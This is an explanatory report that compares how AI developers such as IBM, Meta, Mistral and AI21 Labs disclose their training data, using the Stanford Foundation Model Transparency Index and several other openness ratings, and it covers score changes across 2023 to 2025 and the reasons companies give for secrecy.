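Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report* is the only example from 2025 of full marks on data. IBM names its largest public sources: two big collections of web text (FineWeb and DCLM-Baseline), its own web crawl, and two collections of code (StarCoderdata and GitHub Clean). BigCode assembled StarCoderdata for StarCoder, so IBM could name a source that another developer had already documented.

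IBM also names four organisations that license data to it: OntoChem IT Solutions, Webhose, IEEE and Scale. IBM says it pays three of them a licence fee and that its contract with Webhose forbids it to say more. Wan and colleagues say no other company disclosed its licensed sources, although journalists have reported many such deals.

IBM lists five models that generated synthetic training data for Granite: two of its own Granite code models, two Mixtral models from Mistral and one Phi model from Microsoft. The Index does not require IBM to say what the Mistral and Microsoft models were trained on, so a reader who wants to trace the data further has to rely on whatever those two companies have published.

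IBM described the composition of its training data in more detail than Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba did. It reports 12 trillion tokens of training data for its 8-billion-parameter Granite 3 model. It estimates that 80 per cent of the documents other than code are in English, about 2 per cent each are in French, Spanish and German, and nearly 7 per cent are in no identified language. By subject, 40 per cent of the documents concern finance and business, 10 per cent news and politics, 7 per cent education and science, and 6 per cent health.

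IBM states that it calculated these percentages by counting documents before it cut the text into tokens and before it sampled from the datasets to make the final training mixture. A long scientific paper therefore counts the same as a short product page. If IBM then drew more heavily on some datasets than others, as developers usually do, the share of scientific text that Granite learned from could be well above or below 7 per cent.

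IBM earned five of its 20 points by saying that it did not acquire or train on certain data. It earned the two points on usage data by saying that it does not train on customers' prompts, and the three on sources, instructions and labour by saying that it acquired no new human-made data. Meta earned the same two points on usage data by saying the opposite, that it does train on data from its users.

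IBM's answer on human-made data also needs careful reading, because IBM lists Scale as a licensor, while the Index team's scoring notes use Scale AI as an example of a supplier of new human-made data. Both can be true, since the indicator covers only data that people made specifically for the model and IBM may have licensed existing material. But IBM doesn't explain in its answer what it bought.

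IBM does not publish the whole training set. It earned the external access point because Schellman, an auditor, had access to the data to certify IBM's management of AI. Red Hat staff also have access, but they are not independent because IBM owns Red Hat. IBM earned the point for replicability with an appendix to a technical paper that lists the Granite datasets and links to the public ones. Some of the datasets are IBM's own and not public, but the scorers say that internally developed data needs no further disclosure under this indicator. An outsider could rebuild much of the corpus, including a filtered web collection whose recipe IBM has published, but not all of it.

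Several of IBM's answers also concern models other than its flagship, Granite 3.3. IBM refers readers to the technical paper for Granite 3.0 and gives data sizes for Granite 3 and Granite 4 models. The scorers accepted this, which is reasonable if the models share most of their data, but a reader who needs facts about a particular release should check that release's own documentation.

### AI21 Labs: 66 points and nothing on data properties

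AI21 Labs earned 11 of the 12 acquisition points for Jamba 1.6, more than Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba combined. The missing point was probably for licensed sources, if Wan and colleagues are right that only IBM disclosed those. AI21 also appears to have earned at least two of the three processing points, because its points on other topics are too few to reach its total of 66 otherwise. That would give it 13 or 14 of the 20 points for data.

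AI21 Labs was fairly open about how it acquired its training data, but in 2025 it earned none of the five points for the data's properties. In 2024 it had said that its training corpus contained 1.2 trillion tokens. In 2025 it gave no figure, and it also earned nothing for languages, subjects, outside access or replicability.

A biosecurity analyst using the Index to assess hazardous material might want a rough idea of how much scientific text a model has learned from. A list of suppliers is a start, but the analyst also needs the data's size and its breakdown by subject. AI21 Labs disclosed neither. Its total score is more than double Meta's, but Meta's users are slightly better off on this question because they at least know the size.

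### Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba

Meta earned its five training-data points for Llama 4 by disclosing its acquisition methods, its web crawler, the products that supplied user data, the notice it gives those products' users, and the amount of data. The notice refers users to Meta's Privacy Center, and Meta says it trains only on posts and comments set to public. Meta also tells website owners how to block the crawler it uses for AI training, but says two of its other crawlers may bypass such instructions in some circumstances, such as when a user has requested a page.

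The information Meta withheld is more relevant to the contents of the corpus. Meta says it licenses data but doesn't name the licensors, and it doesn't describe how it processed the data. In 2024 it earned a point for disclosing the instructions it gave to people creating data for Llama 2, but in 2025 it disclosed nothing about such instructions. According to Stanford CRFM's report on Meta, the company disclosed nothing in answer to 14 of the 20 data questions.

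DeepSeek and Alibaba each earned two points for data acquisition and one for data properties. They must have earned them on the same three indicators, because Wan and colleagues found only three indicators on which Alibaba earned a point and DeepSeek did not, and none of those concerns data. DeepSeek's six-point lead comes from other indicators, including three more points on computing power.

The Index team wrote the reports for DeepSeek and Alibaba, which may have lowered their scores on data. On 20 of the 34 upstream indicators (59 per cent), only companies that wrote their own reports earned a point. An outsider would struggle to find some of that information even if the company were willing to share it. But Meta wrote its own report and still scored only two points more than DeepSeek and Alibaba on acquisition, and the same as them on properties.

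### Mistral's zero

Mistral earned no points on the 34 upstream indicators in 2025. All 18 of its points came from what it disclosed about the model and the model's distribution and use. It had scored 55 the year before, including 15 points upstream, and its 37-point fall was the largest of any company. One of several reasons for the fall is that its flagship changed from Mistral 7B to the closed Medium 3.

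The zero means that neither the Index team nor its search agent found enough public information about Medium 3's data, computing power or training methods to award a single point, and that Mistral supplied nothing that changed the result.

### Open and closed developers compared

Open developers scored higher than closed ones on average in 2025, but IBM accounts for much of the difference. The table below uses the final totals and combines the acquisition and properties points, of which there are 17.

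| Group in 2025 | Average total | Median total | Average data points (of 17) | Median data points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five open developers | 50.0 | 32 | 7.8 | 5 |
| Open, without IBM | 38.8 | 31.5 | 5.5 | 4 |
| Eight closed developers | 34.9 | 37 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Closed, without Writer | 29.6 | 35 | 1.4 | 1 |

Without IBM, the highest-scoring open developer, the open average falls from 50 to about 39, four points above the closed average. A fair comparison would also exclude Writer, the highest-scoring closed developer, which lowers the closed average to about 30. However, the open group has a lower median than the closed group, at 32 (DeepSeek's score) compared with 37. More than half of the open-weight developers on this list scored below OpenAI.

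The open developers' lead is more solid on data, where they are ahead on both the average and the median, with or without IBM. The lead is still small in absolute terms among the companies with the best-known models. Meta has five of the 17 points and DeepSeek and Alibaba have three each, while Google has four and Anthropic has three. Among these companies, the open developers disclosed about one more fact about their training data than the closed ones did, which was its size.

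The gap between open and closed developers has also changed a lot, from 20 points in 2023, when they averaged 51 and 31, to 2 points in 2024, when they averaged 59 and 57. With so few companies, one or two changes of flagship model can shift either average by several points, and Mistral, IBM and AI21 Labs all switched between the open and closed groups between 2024 and 2025.

The open group scored so well in 2025 because of IBM and AI21 Labs. Both were among the three highest-scoring closed developers in 2024, before they had an open-weight flagship in the Index, so it is hard to attribute their scores to openness.

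Their customers may be a better explanation. IBM, AI21 Labs and Writer all sell mainly to other businesses, and Wan and colleagues found that companies of this kind earned around five times as many upstream points as the rest. A bank that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of the legal risk, so it has good reason to ask where the data came from. But Amazon, the fourth company in the group, earned only two points for acquisition and none for properties, so selling to businesses isn't enough either.

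Companies that disclose little give different reasons. Google says that describing its training data could help someone poison it by planting harmful material in the sources the company collects from. Anthropic's report describes the missing information as proprietary on 27 of the 100 indicators. Wan and colleagues add that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from saying what they trained on. IBM faces the same pressures but named its datasets and licensors. Wan and colleagues take the wide spread of upstream scores as evidence that disclosure is largely a matter of company choice. The training data scores support this, since even among the five open-weight developers, the points for acquisition and properties range from three to 17.

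## How to compare scores across the three years

The average score on the Index rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), which announced the latest results for Stanford HAI, the institute that houses the Index, treats the fall as real but notes that the criteria had changed. The list of companies, their flagship models and, for some companies, the author of the report had also changed. Comparing only the companies that appear in both 2024 and 2025 removes about two-thirds of the fall.

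The averages below come from the published totals.

| Developers compared | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the edition (10, 14 and 13) | 37.0 | 57.9 | 40.7 |
| Eight scored in both 2023 and 2024 | 39.4 | 58.3 | – |
| Nine scored in both 2024 and 2025 | – | 55.3 | 49.2 |
| Seven that wrote their own reports in both 2024 and 2025 | – | 56.0 | 54.1 |
| Six scored in every edition | 35.8 | 53.8 | 43.0 |

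Scores for training data rose and then fell, as the overall average did. Developers earned about 19 per cent of the available points on data and data labour in 2023 and about 40 per cent in 2024. In 2025 they earned 26 per cent of the points on data acquisition and data properties, the nearest equivalent categories.

### The rise in 2024

The team used the same 100 indicators and the same standards in 2024, so the rise in scores did not come from new questions. Little of it came from new companies, since the eight developers in both editions gained 19 points on average, while the average for the whole list rose by 21.

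The biggest change was that developers wrote their own reports. Bommasani and colleagues found that each developer disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, which raised the average score by 14.2 points. Without this information, the average would have been about 44, seven points above 2023. Some of those seven points probably came from documents that the 2023 search had missed or that companies had published since.

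The 14.2 points are a real gain because the public learned new information. It is less clear whether the companies had become more open in general, since in 2023 the team considered only information the companies had already published.

The team scored the same model in 2023 and 2024 for three developers, which makes their scores unusually easy to compare. AI21 Labs rose from 25 to 75 points for Jurassic-2, Meta gained six points for Llama 2, and OpenAI gained one for GPT-4. AI21 Labs published its first model card for Jurassic-2 during the process, and about half of its 2024 points came from new information. OpenAI's only change was to explain that it had withdrawn its tool for detecting AI-written text because the tool was inaccurate. Since Jurassic-2 had already been released, its low 2023 score mostly reflected how little AI21 Labs had written down.

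The other five returning developers changed their flagship models, which can make trends in the scores misleading. The fall in data access scores from 20 per cent in 2023 to 7 per cent in 2024 reflects changes in which models and developers were scored, and does not show that developers restricted access to their data. In 2023 the ten developers earned four of 20 points, presumably two each for Hugging Face and Stability AI, whose flagships both had public data. By 2024 the list had grown to 14 developers, and StarCoder was the only flagship with public data.

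### Different companies in 2025

Five developers (Hugging Face and its partners, Aleph Alpha, Microsoft, Stability AI and Adept) left the list after 2024, when they averaged 62.6. The four newcomers in 2025 (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5. This change in the list accounts for about 11 of the 17 points by which the overall average fell. The newcomers had no earlier scores, so this part of the drop is not evidence that any company became more secretive.

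Scores for the nine returning companies fell by about six points on average. Seven of the nine scored lower, but the decline was very uneven. Meta and Mistral lost 66 points between them, while the other seven had a net gain of 11.

All nine had new flagship models by then, so the 2025 edition has no equivalent of the Jurassic-2 comparison.

### New questions in 2025

The 2025 edition has 55 new indicators and only nine unchanged ones. Measuring how much this affected the totals would require rescoring the 2024 reports under the 2025 rules, which Wan and colleagues don't attempt. Even the direction of the effect is uncertain, because the team made some questions stricter and others easier.

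IBM's score of 95 shows that a single company could at least answer the new questions. In 2024, developers covered 96 of the old questions only when all 14 were counted together.

Wan and colleagues also compared what the returning companies had written in each year, looking particularly at the nine unchanged indicators. They give examples of companies disclosing less, but no total:

- OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 and named nobody in 2025.
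- Amazon had promised to notify customers of new versions of its Titan models and give them time to switch. For its Nova models, it said that it does not publish its versioning protocol.
- AI21 Labs had reported the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind Jurassic-2. For Jamba it gave none of these figures and referred instead to its suppliers' sustainability programmes.

These are real losses of information, and the new indicators did not cause them. A score can also stay the same when a company gives less detail. AI21 Labs once reported using 768 Nvidia chips and 2,048 Google chips. In 2025 it reported "about 1,500 processors" in a rough 60:40 split, and its score for that indicator did not change.

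### Who wrote the report

In 2025, the seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, while the six whose reports the Index team wrote averaged 25. All four newcomers were in the second group, so their scores were low partly because the companies didn't fill in the answers themselves.

Wan and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap. A company can disclose facts that an outsider would never find, and companies that decline to write a report may also be more secretive in general. To separate the two, they looked at six indicators where a point depends on something the company has already made public, such as its terms of use or the model's weights. The team could find this information no matter who wrote the report. Companies that wrote their own reports still scored higher, with 4.6 points out of six compared with 3.5.

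That is a gap of 18 percentage points on the six public indicators, compared with 29 on the whole Index. Six indicators are too few for a precise estimate, but the companies that did not take part were probably more secretive, and the reporting method made the gap look larger.

The average score of the seven companies that wrote their own reports in both years fell only slightly, from 56.0 to 54.1, because large gains by IBM and Writer offset losses at the other five. Participation was voluntary, and a company that expected a poor score had less reason to take part. The share of contacted companies that took part fell from 74 per cent to 30 per cent, a loss of transparency that the average score doesn't directly measure.

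### Meta's fall from 60 to 31

Meta wrote its own report in both 2024 and 2025, and its flagship was open-weight both times. That leaves two main explanations for its 29-point fall: the new indicators, and less disclosure about Llama 4 than about Llama 2. (Wan and colleagues at one point give the fall as 23 points, which is actually the change since 2023.)

Plenty of evidence suggests that Meta disclosed less. It published a technical report for Llama 2 but none for Llama 4. The Llama 2 report set out three categories of risky behaviour that the model should avoid, and Wan and colleagues found no equivalent for Llama 4. They also found that Meta no longer described the stages of training or the objective of each stage. Meta said in 2024 that it used 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips, but in 2025 it gave the type of chip and the total hours of use without the number of chips.

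Meta still documented some aspects of its models. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) assembles a fairly detailed account of the architecture from Meta's release materials, including how the larger Maverick model alternates between two kinds of layer. In 2025, Meta earned three of the four points for information about the model itself, but only one of five for risks and none of five for steps to reduce them.

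Other companies' results give a rough idea of how much the new questions mattered. OpenAI, AI21 Labs, Google and Amazon also wrote their own reports in both years, and their scores fell by between two and 14 points. If the new questions lowered Meta's score by no more than the 14 points OpenAI lost, at least half of Meta's fall came from disclosing less. This is only an estimate, because the new list may have lowered Meta's score more than the others'. Several of the new questions concern business customers, for example, while Meta deals mainly with consumers.

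Meta's total score roughly halved between 2024 and 2025, but its disclosure about training data fell less. Of the 29 points it lost, eight were upstream, 13 concerned the model and eight concerned its distribution and use. Meta already disclosed fairly little about its data in 2024, when it earned six of 17 points on data and data labour. In 2025 it earned five of 20.

According to *Life After Llama*, an article on Meta's later change of strategy, critics alleged that the training data for Llama 4 contained the answers to benchmark tests. Outsiders could not check this from Meta's documentation, because Meta hadn't published the data or described how it was processed. None of the 13 companies in the 2025 edition adequately disclosed the overlap between its training data and the tests it reported.

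### Mistral's fall from 55 to 18

Mistral's score is harder to interpret because three things changed at once: the team used new indicators, Mistral's flagship changed from the open Mistral 7B to the closed Medium 3, and the company did not write a report. Mistral lost all 15 of its upstream points and another 22 points across the model, its distribution, and its use.

The missing report probably affects the upstream scores most. In 2024, developers earned half of the available points for data labour, but only 36 per cent if one excludes Microsoft, Mistral, and BigCode with its partners, which reported using no outside data workers. Those two percentages are consistent only if each of the three earned all seven points. Nearly half of Mistral's upstream points in 2024 therefore came from stating that it used no outside data workers.

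The 2025 rules also gave credit for statements of this kind, and IBM earned three points with one. Nobody made such a statement about Medium 3, so Mistral got no points. Mistral may have started using outside workers in the meantime, or it may not have answered.

The switch to a closed model probably lowered Mistral's score by a few points directly. Mistral lost the point for open weights and earned none of the four points for information about the model, while every open developer earned at least three of those four. People who download a model can inspect its size and architecture, so an open developer gives up little by stating them. The timing may also have lowered the score, because Mistral released Medium 3 on 7 May 2025, according to Epoch AI's database entry *Mistral Medium 3*, and the Index team gathered its information in May and June.

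Neither the closed model nor the missing report is enough to explain the whole fall. Anthropic also wrote a report in 2024 but not in 2025, and lost only five points. But Anthropic's flagship was closed in both years, and its staff discussed the draft at length with the Index team. Wan and colleagues name only Anthropic and DeepSeek as companies that did so without writing a report.

Mistral's policy is not to discuss the training data of its open or commercial models. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* quotes the company's help pages: "We do not communicate on our training datasets." An open flagship in 2025 would probably have raised Mistral's total score but earned it few points for data.

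### IBM's rise from 64 to 95

IBM was scored on the same new indicators as Meta and gained 31 points: 12 upstream, 6 on the model and 13 on its distribution and use. Its flagship changed from a closed Granite model to an open one, but only one of the 100 indicators directly gives a point for open weights. IBM wrote its own report in both years and followed the example answers closely in 2025, so part of the rise came from the effort it put into reporting.

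Much of the rest is substantive new information. IBM estimated that its Granite 3 8B model cost $10 million: $4 million for processing data, and $2 million each for experiments with training settings, the final pretraining run and later training. Only one other company, Writer, gave a comparable figure. The gap between Meta's and IBM's scores grew from four points in 2024 to 64 a year later. The new indicators can explain some of that increase, but probably not most of it.

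### Why companies say so little about data

In 2024, Bommasani and colleagues asked developers why they withheld particular facts. Some had the information but feared legal trouble or the loss of trade secrets. Others did not have it, and producing it would have been expensive. At large companies, a disclosure might also need approval from lawyers, engineers, product managers and executives, which sometimes prevented it.

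Legal risk is the strongest explanation for why companies don't disclose their training data sources. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case in 2025, and any company that lists the books or websites it copied may be helping someone sue it. Private information and illegal material, such as child abuse imagery, also create legal risk. Aleph Alpha gave a different legal reason for not sharing its data, saying German copyright law required it to delete the data after training.

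These arguments justify less secrecy than companies use them to defend. Aleph Alpha's reason applies only to handing over data. A developer could still publish the size of its corpus or the mix of languages without identifying any copyrighted work. Licensed data should be even safer to describe, because the developer has permission to use it, yet only IBM named its licensors. A company may worry that naming the publishers it pays will encourage others to ask for money, but that concern is more commercial than legal.

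Developers spend a lot on finding a data mixture that works, so competition is a plausible reason for keeping the exact mixture secret. Google makes a similar argument about computing power, saying that rivals could combine several published figures to work out its methods. Anthropic is less persuasive because its report repeats one sentence about competitive advantage for many unrelated indicators, each of which would need its own argument.

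Google's argument about data poisoning is a reasonable objection to publishing a detailed list of sources that the developer will use again. But Google also didn't disclose the amount of data or its languages, and the argument does little to justify that. Secrecy about sources also offers only limited protection, because attackers can guess that a large developer collects from popular public websites.

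IBM earned full marks on all 20 data questions, so a large American company can answer them despite these risks. Other companies may have more to lose by doing so. IBM spent $10 million on a fairly small model, and its methods may be less valuable to competitors than those behind the most capable models. Wan and colleagues note that the developers thought to use the most computing power for training are also the most secretive about it. IBM also has more to gain from disclosure, because it advertises Granite to businesses by contrasting it with models trained on pirated data.

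IBM's example is therefore stronger evidence that disclosure is possible than that it is inexpensive. Meta, Google and Mistral still choose to withhold even basic facts that IBM published, such as the mix of languages.

Some developers told Bommasani and colleagues that they share much more information with customers than with the public. A low score therefore doesn't prove that a buyer can't get it. A government department considering a model should ask the developer directly, and could make the answers a condition of the contract.

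### Releases since the 2025 edition

The Index team does not appear to have published a 2026 edition by early December 2026. In July, the project's website still listed the December 2025 edition as the latest. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) is a separate publication with a similar name. It says that transparency declined in 2025 after improving the year before, but it contains no new round of scores.

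Meta's 31 points are already out of date as a guide to its newer models. About a year after Llama 4, Meta released Muse Spark, a closed model available through its own app and website. *Life After Llama* lists the model's parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. Meta did say that more than 1,000 physicians helped prepare training data on health, which is more than it said about human-made data for Llama 4. Based on these disclosures, Meta would probably lose the points it earned in the 2025 Index for data size, open weights and model architecture.

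Muse Spark doesn't necessarily mean Meta has given up on open models. In September 2026, Mozilla reported that a major US developer had recently returned to releasing open weights, but did not name the developer.

Mistral has gone back to releasing large open-weight models without changing its policy on data. It published the weights of Mistral Large 3 under the Apache 2 licence, but the European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3* entry lists no information about the pretraining data. In May 2026 Mistral announced Medium 3.5, a successor to the model that scored 18 (Mistral AI, 2026). The Foundation Model Transparency Index has not scored either model.

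Mistral has disclosed somewhat more where European law requires it to. In its public summary of training content for a small model, Ministral 3 3B, Mistral AI (2026) says that the data is multilingual and that it collected the most recent material in July 2025. The summary omits a list of the websites Mistral crawled and a full list of its large public datasets, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *Ministral 3 3B* assessment. It still contains more about training data than the Index team could find for Medium 3.

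## How other openness ratings score the same developers

The Index has never scored AI2, and it has scored only one open model each from BigScience and Mistral. Openness ratings cover much of what it leaves out, because they grade individual models from public evidence and don't need the developer to take part. They also give more weight to whether outsiders can get the training data itself, while the Index mostly gives developers credit for describing it.

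Three outside assessments cover most of these developers. Artificial Analysis (2025), a benchmarking company, launched an Openness Index in December 2025 that scores each model out of 100. A small team of academics and community members at Radboud University in the Netherlands maintains the European Open Source AI Index, which checks models against a list of criteria and ranks them. In 2024, volunteers tested the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI on about a dozen models, though the initiative doesn't score models.

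| Assessment | OLMo (AI2) | BLOOM or BLOOMZ (BigScience) | Llama (Meta) | Mistral's models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis, access to pretraining data, 0 to 3 | 3 (OLMo 3) | Not among the 15 top-ranked models | 1 (Llama 3.3 70B) | 0 (Magistral Small 1.2) |
| European Open Source AI Index, place among 123 models in August 2026 | 4th | 3rd | 86th (Llama 4) | 96th (Mistral Large 3) |
| Open Source Initiative trial, 2024 | Passed | Would probably pass under another licence | Failed (Llama 2) | Failed (Mixtral) |

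AI2 does well on all three. BigScience does nearly as well, and its one failure concerns the licence, not the data. Meta and Mistral do badly, although both let people download the models.

### Artificial Analysis and its 0-to-3 grades

Artificial Analysis awards up to 18 points and converts the total to a score out of 100. Six points are for the weights and their licence, six for the training data and its licence, and six for the training method and code. The company assigns the grades itself from what developers have published, choosing whichever of four descriptions fits best. Artificial Analysis defines the levels for access to pretraining data like this:

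- Level 0: the developer discloses nothing, or refers to its data only in general terms.
- Level 1: it gives some detail, such as the names of datasets, its approach to filtering, or how the tokens divide between sources.
- Level 2: it gives full details of every source, including the ones it withholds, and releases more than a trillion tokens of the data.
- Level 3: it discloses all the training data that someone with the original code would need to reproduce the final model.

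OLMo 3 earns 16 of the 18 points, which gives it a score of 89. It loses the other two because the licence on AI2's data requires attribution. In early December 2026, this was the highest score Artificial Analysis listed, and 14 models had it, eight of them from AI2. The other six came from the Swiss AI Initiative, which makes Apertus, and the Institute of Foundation Models, which makes the K2 family.

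Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B v2 is an example of level 2, since Nvidia described all its data sources and released a large part of the data. The model scored 67 overall.

The overall score is a poor guide to pretraining data. The company averages its data grades across pretraining and later training, so a developer that goes from level 0 to level 3 on access to pretraining data gains only 1.5 of the 18 points, or about eight out of 100. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gets all six points for its weights and licence, which are worth 33 out of 100, but its grade for pretraining data is 0. The company also publishes the separate data grades, which are a better guide to training data.

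Mistral's result shows why pretraining and later training need separate grades. Magistral Small 1.2, an open-weight reasoning model, gets 1 for the data Mistral used to tune it and 0 for pretraining data. Most of the model's knowledge comes from pretraining, so the lower grade matters more to someone worried about dangerous knowledge.

The top grades also need checking. Artificial Analysis warns that a model built on another company's base model may lose marks for what that company hasn't disclosed. Yet it gives AI2's Molmo 7B-D, a model for images and text, the full 3 for pretraining data. AI2 built Molmo 7B-D on Qwen2, whose pretraining data Alibaba has not released. The grade looks too high unless Artificial Analysis is counting only the data AI2 added.

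### The European Open Source AI Index

The European Open Source AI Index covers availability, documentation and access. Its team grades each criterion as open, partial or closed. The index had 14 criteria in September 2025 and now has 12, after dropping one on packaged releases and one on access through an API. According to its *Llama 4* entry, the criterion for pretraining data is whether the sources are "comprehensively documented and made available". Another criterion applies the same test to the data used for tuning, and a third requires a datasheet, a standard document that describes a dataset.

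The European Open Source AI Index's *OLMo* entry shows what a developer can offer under these criteria. For OLMo 3.1 32B, it links to a main pretraining dataset, whose name gives its size as 5.5 trillion tokens, and to two later mixes of 100 billion tokens each. AI2 has also released the tuning data, the training code and datasheets for all of these datasets. A sceptical user can therefore download the corpus and search it for a particular document.

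BigScience's documentation is older but still very detailed. In a guide for the same index, Dingemanse (2024) compares BigScience's BLOOMZ with Llama 3.1. BigScience documented the base model's training data, named the collection of prompts it used for tuning, and provided a datasheet. For Llama, Dingemanse found only a statement that Meta had used a new mix of publicly available data, and concluded that Meta had phrased the statement to reduce its legal exposure.

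Dingemanse probably rates Llama 3.1 too harshly. The statements the guide quotes seem to come from Meta's 2023 paper on Llama 2. Meta's 2024 paper on the Llama 3 models gave approximate shares of general knowledge, mathematics, code and other languages in the training data, and described how the company cleaned its web data. This would explain why Artificial Analysis gives Llama 3.3 a 1 instead of a 0. Meta still did not name or release its datasets, so neither rater could have scored Llama close to OLMo.

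Mistral's entry for Large 3 is much shorter. Besides the missing pretraining data, the European Open Source AI Index records no information about the tuning data and no training code. The entry's link for Mistral's model card mistakenly leads to a model from another company, MiniMax. The error doesn't affect the finding on data, but it is a reason to check an entry's links before relying on it.

The exact order near the top means little. The index's team called OLMo the leading "openness champion" in August 2025. It was third in April 2026 and fourth in August 2026, behind YuLan-Mini (from a Chinese university group), Apertus and BLOOMZ. As far as OLMo's entry shows, AI2 had not withdrawn anything between those dates. With only 12 criteria, a change in one grade or in the list of criteria can reorder models that are almost equally open.

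Models from the same developer can also rank far apart. In the European Open Source AI Index, two smaller Meta models, a speech recogniser and a language model called MobileLLM, rank 16th and 17th, while Llama 3 ranks 117th. AI2's rankings vary too. Its Tülu model ranks 33rd, and AI2 built the listed version on Meta's Llama 3.1. AI2 can release the data it used to tune Tülu, but not Meta's pretraining data.

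In practice, the data criterion is laxer than its wording suggests. Blankvoort (2026), in *Assessing data transparency*, explains that the team accepts any one of four disclosures:

- a list of data sources, which mainly helps people check legal rights
- the exact mixture of data, which mainly helps researchers study the model
- the filtering method, which mainly helps people reproduce the work
- the full dataset, which mainly helps people develop new open models

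A model can therefore pass as having open data even if its developer has released none. Blankvoort acknowledges this and advises readers to check whether the data is open enough for their own purpose. OLMo's entry links to the data itself, so the looser rule makes no difference there.

### Llama 4 under two ratings

The Foundation Model Transparency Index and the European index both graded the same short passage from the Llama 4 model card, in which Meta describes its data sources in general terms.

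The Stanford CRFM scorers gave Meta two points for this passage, one for describing how it acquired data and one for naming the products that supplied user data. Neither point requires Meta to let anyone outside the company see any of that data.

For Llama 4's pretraining data, the European index only quotes the same passage. Its criterion requires comprehensive documentation and available data, and the passage provides neither. For the tuning data, the entry contains only an assurance from Meta about quality. The index also notes that Meta supplied no datasheet.

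The two ratings are compatible. The Index team divides disclosure into narrow questions, so Meta can get credit for one useful fact even if it withholds most of the rest. The European team asks one broad question about pretraining data, which Meta's disclosures barely answer. The Index is more useful for finding out whether Meta trains on Instagram posts, while the European entry shows that readers can't search the corpus for virology papers.

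IBM's results differ even more. IBM earned all 20 data points on the Index in 2025, but its Granite model is 71st on the European list, ten places below gpt-oss. This comparison is less exact, because the European team assessed Granite 4.0 rather than 3.3 and the European ranking covers all 12 criteria. But the difference is probably partly because IBM describes its data very well but keeps some of it private. Granite 3.3 could not reach level 3 on the Artificial Analysis scale for the same reason.

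Fully open releases can also miss points on the Index. Those in Islam and Zaman's audit all missed the point for language composition. Wan and colleagues give only two of their 20 points on data for outside access and for data that others could reassemble. The other 18 depend on what a developer writes about its data.

### Whether a description can stand in for the data

The Open Source Initiative released version 1.0 of its definition in October 2024. It applies a pass-or-fail test. Besides the weights and the code, a developer must provide enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The definition specifies three things:

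1. a complete description of all the data, including data the developer can't share, with its origin and the methods used to select, label, process and filter it
2. a list of all publicly available training data and where to get it
3. a list of all training data that others can obtain from third parties, including for a fee

The replicability indicator in the 2025 edition of the Index requires much the same two lists. Neither requires the developer to provide the data.

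The volunteers who tested the definition in 2024 found that OLMo, EleutherAI's Pythia, Google's T5, and LLM360's Amber and CrystalCoder met it. They thought BLOOM would probably pass if BigScience changed its licence, which forbids certain harmful uses. Open-source licences have to permit any use. Llama 2, Mistral's Mixtral, Microsoft's Phi-2 and xAI's Grok failed. The organisation describes these results as part of the drafting process and doesn't certify individual models.

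Llama's failure attracted the most attention because Meta had called the models open source. *Open Source Initiative presents AI definition*, from heise online, reported that Llama did not qualify because its training data was missing, even though Meta had published the weights and disclosed a lot about the architecture.

Few of the best-known models would pass today. None of the sixteen in Mozilla's August 2026 comparison came with the data recipe the definition requires. This finding is best understood as a result about prominent models, since other models may still qualify. In September, the Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) named OLMo as an example of open-source AI, so either OLMo was not among the sixteen or the two organisations disagree about it. Mozilla's own introduction also mentions a Swiss model released with its weights, data and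 training code.

Mozilla's chart also has a confusing note, which presents the ten points of the Open Source Initiative's older software definition as its definition. That definition has no requirement for training data. The data recipe requirement comes from the separate AI definition, so a reader who checked the sixteen releases against the printed list would be applying the wrong test.

A licence can also make a model seem more open than it is. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* reports that half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's report have a licence the Initiative approves, but warns that this isn't enough to meet its definition of open source AI. Mistral Large 3 has an approved licence but no published account of its training data.

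The main argument for accepting a description of the training data in place of the data itself is that developers often can't lawfully share what they can lawfully use. Kowatek's *Open source LLMs hit Europe’s digital sovereignty roadmap* gives the Open Source Initiative's reason for not making data mandatory: many models are trained on proprietary data or on data that others may not redistribute. It describes the same problem at OpenEuroLLM, a project to build open models for Europe that wants everything to be open but also wants the best possible models. European copyright law lets the project train on material it may not be allowed to share. If the definition required the data, a developer in this position would have to choose between a weaker model and losing the open-source label. A hospital that trained a model on patient records could not qualify, however carefully it documented them.

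The European Open Source AI Index's team takes the opposite side. *OSAI without data?*, an unfinished article by the team, calls for full access to training data sources in its subtitle. When Mistral released Large 3, Liesenfeld (2025), a co-founder of the index, argued that without documented data, outsiders can't properly evaluate a model's performance or test whether it complies with the law. Liesenfeld accused Mistral of open-washing and pointed out that it had recently signed a letter from the Open Source Initiative in favour of open data. But the team accepts a list of sources under its own grading rule, which is less than the Open Source Initiative requires.

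The Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI lets a developer provide a detailed description of the training data instead of the data itself. An example in the Initiative's own September article is one of the better arguments against this compromise. The article describes a study in which researchers added new information to OLMo's training data and observed how the model memorised and forgot it, and says the study was possible only because OLMo is open-source AI. But the researchers needed the full dataset, along with checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), so a description of the data would not have been enough.

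A description of training data may be enough to build a similar model, provided that the listed sources still exist and the builder can afford the computing power. It can also help a copyright owner find out which collections a developer used. It is much less useful for checking whether a particular document was in the training data, since even an accurate account of a web crawl won't list every page. The government department worried about biological weapons needs to do this kind of check. It could search OLMo's corpus for papers on altering viruses, but with a model that qualified through a description alone, it would have to trust the developer's account of what was there.

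Blankvoort notes that many datasets with open licences still contain copyrighted material, so people who care about rights need to know how the developer collected the data, even when the data is released. The strongest disclosure therefore includes both the data and a good description of it, which AI2 provides for OLMo.

Other groups avoid the dispute by grading openness in steps. The Model Openness Framework, which researchers working with the Linux Foundation published in 2024, has three classes. The lowest requires a data card, a short description of the training data, while the highest, called "open science", requires the datasets. Developers normally assess their own models with an online tool, so the classes add little to a comparison of AI2, BigScience, Meta and Mistral.

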